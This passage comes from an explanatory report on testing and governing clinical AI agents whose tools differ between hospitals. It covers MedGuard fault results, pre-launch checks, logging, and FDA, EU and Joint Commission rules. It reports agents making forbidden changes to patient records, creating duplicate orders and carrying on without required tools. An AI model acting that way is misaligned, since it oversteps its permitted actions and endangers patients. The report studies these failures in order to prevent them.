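5. If several have appeared, or the check fails, it leaves the outcome open.

On tasks each model could complete without faults, MedGuard raised safe success by 13.7–46.6 percentage points. The table shows five of the nine model set-ups. The first three columns cover all tasks, including those the model couldn't complete without faults. The last column counts the runs that involved a forbidden change, out of the 202 fault runs that required a change to the record.

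| Model | Safe success, no faults | Faults, no MedGuard | Faults, with MedGuard | Forbidden changes, without → with MedGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3% | 51.2% | 75.9% | 36 → 13 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 70.2% | 47.5% | 75.6% | 73 → 48 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59.2% | 37.5% | 46.0% | 67 → 5 |
| Phi-4-mini | 23.5% | 6.7% | 14.1% | 22 → 71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 7.6% | 13.5% | 125 → 174 |

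Phi and Llama completed more tasks safely with MedGuard but also made more forbidden changes. Two other set-ups showed the same pattern. Reporting only the success rate would make MedGuard look like an improvement for all four.

Counting only harmful actions can also mislead, because an agent may take fewer of them while leaving more of its work undone. In a further set of tasks, MedGuard reduced Qwen3.5's forbidden changes from 12 to none, but safe successes fell from 481 to 297 of 732 runs. Judging by the logs, successes may have fallen because MedGuard had replaced detailed error messages with a general one, so the model no longer saw what was wrong with its invalid requests and kept repeating them.

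MedGuard did prevent duplicate orders in one specific case, when the system had saved an order without confirming it. For 60 such orders, a simple retry rule led the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B to create 51 duplicates, while no model created any with MedGuard. But the method assumes that a saved order appears in the record at once and that nobody else is placing the same order. When the researchers hid the saved order from MedGuard's check, all four models they tested failed in all 60 runs. A hospital whose agent searches a copy of the records that updates once a day, like the one at Keio University Hospital, could not rely on this check.

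Zhan and colleagues gave four models a written checklist for verifying patients, evidence and orders. MedGuard outperformed the checklist by 14 to 19 points for three of the models and made no clear difference for Llama. But on 100 questions from another set of hospital records, MedGuard did not clearly outperform the checklist for any of the four, so its advantage may depend on the type of task.

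All the models in these experiments have at most about 20 billion parameters, so larger ones may fail less often or in other ways. The tasks also come from only ten templates, and no clinician assessed how the errors would have affected patients.

Interface drift is the most relevant of the six faults for a test across hospitals, because two sites may well expect different search terms. MedToolFault has no condition in which a tool is missing or several tools do the same job. A developer could add both conditions and keep the checks of the final record, but would need new labels, because leaving out a required order always counts as a failure in MedToolFault. At a site with no ordering tool, the agent should leave the order out and tell the doctor why.

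## What should a hospital check before and after it switches an agent on?

A developer can test an agent with many sets of tools, but the hospital that receives it has only one set and needs to know whether the agent is safe with those tools. Six checks can help before launch: an inventory of the tools, a comparison with the configuration that was evaluated, a list of impossible tasks, a minimum tool set, a trial run outside patient care, and named staff who take over when the agent stops. After launch, the hospital has to notice when its tools change.

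No study has measured whether these checks prevent harm. Most are inferred from the failures described in earlier sections. Official rules deal mainly with changes to an AI product as a whole, so a hospital can't rely on them to catch a change in one of the agent's tools.

### Comparing the tools with those in the evaluation

The hospital should take the inventory of tools from the running agent, under each type of login. The inventory should list each tool's full description, inputs, outputs, version and permissions, the patients its developers validated it on, and who maintains it. Someone should then call every tool once on an invented test patient. At Keio University Hospital, only a real call would have revealed the blocked fields.

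The hospital then compares this inventory with the configuration the developer used to evaluate the agent. If the developer can't supply that configuration, nobody can tell whether the published score applies.

Suppose Hospital B buys an agent that its developer evaluated at Hospital A.

| Step | Tool at Hospital A | Tool at Hospital B | Does the result from A still apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the body region and image type | Two classifiers | Same | Partly, because the patients differ |
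| Find abnormalities | Chest X-ray detector | Same | Partly, because the patients differ |
| Diagnose | Chest X-ray diagnosis tool | Same | Partly, because the patients differ |
| Write the report | Chest X-ray generator | CT generator | No |

Chest X-ray reports therefore go on the list of tasks that the agent can't do at Hospital B. CT reports may belong there too. The generator handles CT, but if the detector and the diagnosis tool accept only X-rays, the generator has no CT findings to work from. The agent could still find abnormalities on chest X-rays and suggest a diagnosis, while a radiologist writes the report.

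In that case, no task at Hospital B needs the CT generator, and the agent might misuse it on an X-ray. The hospital should take the generator off the agent's tool list until the other CT tools are available there.

Staff should see the list of impossible tasks, and the program around the agent should reject requests for those tasks where it can recognise them. The hospital shouldn't rely on the model to reject them, because many models carry on without a tool they need.

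Hospital B could look for a chest X-ray report generator to buy. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave a Breakthrough designation in 2026 to two such products, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read. Both draft reports for a radiologist to review. The designation is meant to speed up development and review, but it does not mean that the FDA has cleared a product for sale.

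### A minimum tool set

A tool can also disappear after launch, so the hospital should decide in advance which missing tools would require switching the agent off. It can decide this task by task. To deliver chest X-ray findings and a diagnosis, Hospital B's agent needs the two classifiers, the detector, the diagnosis tool and a tool that retrieves the right patient's image. Searching earlier reports is useful but not essential, so the agent could continue without it and note that it did not compare the X-ray with older images.

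Before each run, the surrounding program checks that the required tools are on the list. If the diagnosis tool is missing, the agent can still report only the abnormalities, provided the hospital has approved and tested that as a separate task. If the image retrieval tool is missing, the agent stays off.

A tool can be on the list and still not work, so once a day the program could also send the detector a stored X-ray with a known collapsed lung and compare the result with the expected one.

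Switching the agent off is also risky if staff depend on it. The hospital has to keep its ordinary way of doing each task available, with enough people who still know how to use it.

### A trial run outside care

In a silent trial, the agent works on current cases, but only the evaluators can read its output. The program blocks every change to the record. At Hospital B, radiologists could compare the agent's findings with the reports they wrote as usual.

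The trial should include requests the agent ought to hand back. A filter can catch the words "chest X-ray report", but not a request to "report this image", so the evaluators need to see what the model does when the filter misses one. If Hospital B receives five such requests a day, a two-week trial covers 70. If the agent wrote an unsupported report in 5% of them, the trial would have a 97% chance of including at least one unsupported report. If it did so in 1%, the chance would be about 50%. To test for rare but dangerous mistakes, the hospital should add past cases to the trial.

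A silent trial is a poor test of tasks that change the record. If the program blocks an order, the order doesn't appear in the agent's next search, and the rest of the run differs from what would happen in live use. The hospital can test these tasks on a copy of the system with invented patients. A silent trial also can't show how staff react to the agent, so a clinician should approve each output during the first weeks of live use.

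### Staff who take over

Handing a task back protects the patient only if somebody else then does it. For each reason the agent might hand a task back, the hospital should name a role to take over, a deputy and a time limit.

| What Hospital B's agent hands back | Who receives it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray findings without a report | Duty radiologist | The radiologist reads the image and writes the report |
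| A notice that a required tool is missing or gave the wrong result on the stored X-ray | Imaging IT staff on call | They restore the tool and test it before the agent restarts |
| A request with no image, or with images from two patients | The doctor who made the request | The doctor corrects the request |

The message should name the missing capability and the tool that produced each finding. Otherwise, the radiologist might mistake partial results for a finished report.

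### What should trigger a new test?

A hospital doesn't have to repeat every test after every change.

| Change | What could go wrong | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Tool added | The agent confuses it with a similar tool | Tasks that could use either tool, and tasks that were impossible before |
| Tool removed | A task becomes impossible, and the agent carries on | The task list and minimum tool sets, then whether the agent stops |
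| Tool renamed or given a new description | The agent no longer recognises it | Tasks that use the tool |
| Tool updated under the same name | Its results, units or limits change | The tool alone on known cases, then tasks that use it |
| New permissions | The agent loses data or becomes able to place orders | Tasks that read or change the data concerned |
| New model version | Any choice, refusal or input may change | Everything |

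A tool update that keeps the same name deserves more attention than a name change, although people are less likely to notice it. In the OpenAgent experiment, changes in meaning did far more damage than changes in name.

If the vendor runs the model on its own computers, it can switch to a new version without the hospital doing anything. The contract should require notice and let the hospital keep the old version until it has finished testing the new one. A security fix may be too urgent to wait for full testing. The hospital could then run a short set of critical cases first, including several impossible tasks, and leave the agent off for any task it fails.

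Someone must also have the authority to keep the agent off. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Joint Commission, CHAI Provide Framework for AI Use in Clinical Settings* recommends a group with clinical, IT and risk management staff to oversee AI. Such a group could approve each new configuration.

### What to log

A missing tool may leave no error in the log, only fewer calls, because an agent seldom calls a tool that isn't on its list. The program should save the complete tool list at the start of each run, along with the model version and the user's role. It can also compute a fingerprint, a short code that changes if any character in the definitions or permissions changes. If the fingerprint differs from the approved one, the program alerts the person responsible for the agent.

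A fingerprint can't detect a change that leaves the tool's definition the same, such as retraining the detector. The daily test with a stored X-ray may catch that, and so may the number of calls. If the agent normally calls the detector 30 times a day, spread evenly, six hours without a call would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 such periods, so the program should raise an alarm. For a tool that the agent calls twice a week, two days without a call would happen by chance more than half the time, so only a regular test call can quickly show that the tool has stopped working.

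The log should also contain every call with its inputs and result, the final answer, and the reason for each task handed back. If the chest X-ray detector disappeared from Hospital B's list, calls to it would stop and the number of tasks handed back should rise. If it didn't, the agent might be giving findings without the detector, and staff should check its recent answers.

The hospital-agent design by Yang and colleagues would store every change to a clinical document as a permanent, numbered entry, so that staff could reconstruct the order of events. A hospital could record changes to its tool list the same way. These logs contain patient data and need the same protection as the medical record.

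### US rules on planned changes

In the United States, the manufacturer of an AI medical device generally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (current version August 2025) explains how to avoid a separate application for each change. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also sets out when a change still requires a new submission.

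The FDA's December 2024 version of this guidance covers changes to the model and some changes around it, such as updates to compatible software and hardware. It also allows for changes that differ between clinical sites, if the plan describes the local conditions that justify them. A manufacturer could perhaps use these provisions to plan for different tools at different hospitals. But the recommendations apply to manufacturers of software that counts as a medical device. They don't require a hospital to retest an agent after the hospital removes its own laboratory search tool.

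One recommendation that can still help hospitals is that manufacturers tell users about updates that affect a device's performance, inputs or use. A hospital can run tests each time it receives such a notice.

On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, including agents, and asked for comments by 19 October. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA recognises that such a device can change through its prompts, retrieval methods or orchestration logic as well as its model. Orchestration logic controls the sequence of steps, so changing it is close to changing tools. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor policy, so it creates no duty to test. More than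 500 comments gave the FDA widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires hospitals that use high-risk AI systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the systems, monitor how they work and keep their logs for at least six months. If a system may present a risk, the hospital must stop using it and inform the provider. These duties were due to start in August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the type of system, but the EU postponed them in July 2026.

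The duties apply to the system as a whole and do not mention an agent's tools, but a change in tools could still matter. If the provider's instructions specify a set of tools, a hospital that removes one is no longer following the instructions. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system can also take on the provider's much heavier duties. Whether adding a tool counts as a substantial modification would depend partly on whether the provider had planned for it in its original assessment.

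### US accreditation guidance

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US health systems, published guidance on AI in 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*, hospitals should ask vendors how they validated a product and whether it can be validated locally, name the people responsible for monitoring it, and test it regularly. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) lists testing on local data among the recommended steps.

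The guidance leaves hospitals considerable freedom. According to the National Law Review's summary, a hospital validates a product before use by reviewing the vendor's tests, which might never have included the hospital's tools. CHAI says each organisation can interpret local validation flexibly.

Since 1 June 2026, the Joint Commission (2026) has also offered a voluntary certification. It covers an organisation's governance, data management, monitoring and training, but does not validate individual AI products. Both the guidance and the certification use "AI tool" to mean a whole product, not a function that an agent calls. The continuous monitoring they recommend is broad enough to cover changes in those functions, but each hospital has to decide whether such a change requires a new test.

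### Can a small hospital afford this?

A small hospital may lack the staff for all these checks, though the computing is probably a minor cost. In *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026), the most accurate agent used about 169,000 tokens per simulated diagnosis, compared with about 15,000 for its underlying model alone. At that rate, running 200 cases three times would take about 101 million tokens, or roughly $500 at an assumed price of $5 per million. A clinician who spent ten minutes checking each case only once would need about 33 hours, and part of that work would recur after each major change.

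The organisations behind the guidance say it suits small hospitals. CHAI (2026) says its new governance playbooks can be used at any level of resources, and Olsen (2026), in *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*, reports that the Joint Commission designed its certification for small rural clinics as well as major health systems. But the first organisation to earn it, Hackensack Meridian Health, has 18 hospitals and already had several AI governance committees, according to TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification*. This one early certificate doesn't show whether small hospitals can manage the same.

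Hospitals could share the work of writing test cases. A common set of X-rays with confirmed findings would save each hospital from collecting its own. Each hospital would still need its own answer key, but software could produce most of it. Shared cases would also miss local codes and patients, and a developer might train its agent on the shared set.

The vendor could run the tests on the hospital's own configuration. It knows the software and can spread the cost of staff and equipment over many customers. But it has an interest in a good result, and Epic's reported figures for its sepsis model were well above those that Wong and colleagues measured in Michigan. The hospital could reduce this risk by choosing some of the cases itself, keeping them secret until the test and having its own clinician check the answers.

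Giving the agent fewer tasks is the most dependable way to save on testing, because fewer tools and cases need to be tested. If Hospital B used its agent only to find abnormalities on chest X-rays, it could remove ordering, messaging and report tools from the list of tools to test. But an agent with so few uses may not be worth its price, and staff may ask it to do more than the hospital has tested. Each additional task would need its own test before the hospital allowed it. If the hospital can't afford to test a task that changes patients' records, its staff should keep doing that task themselves.
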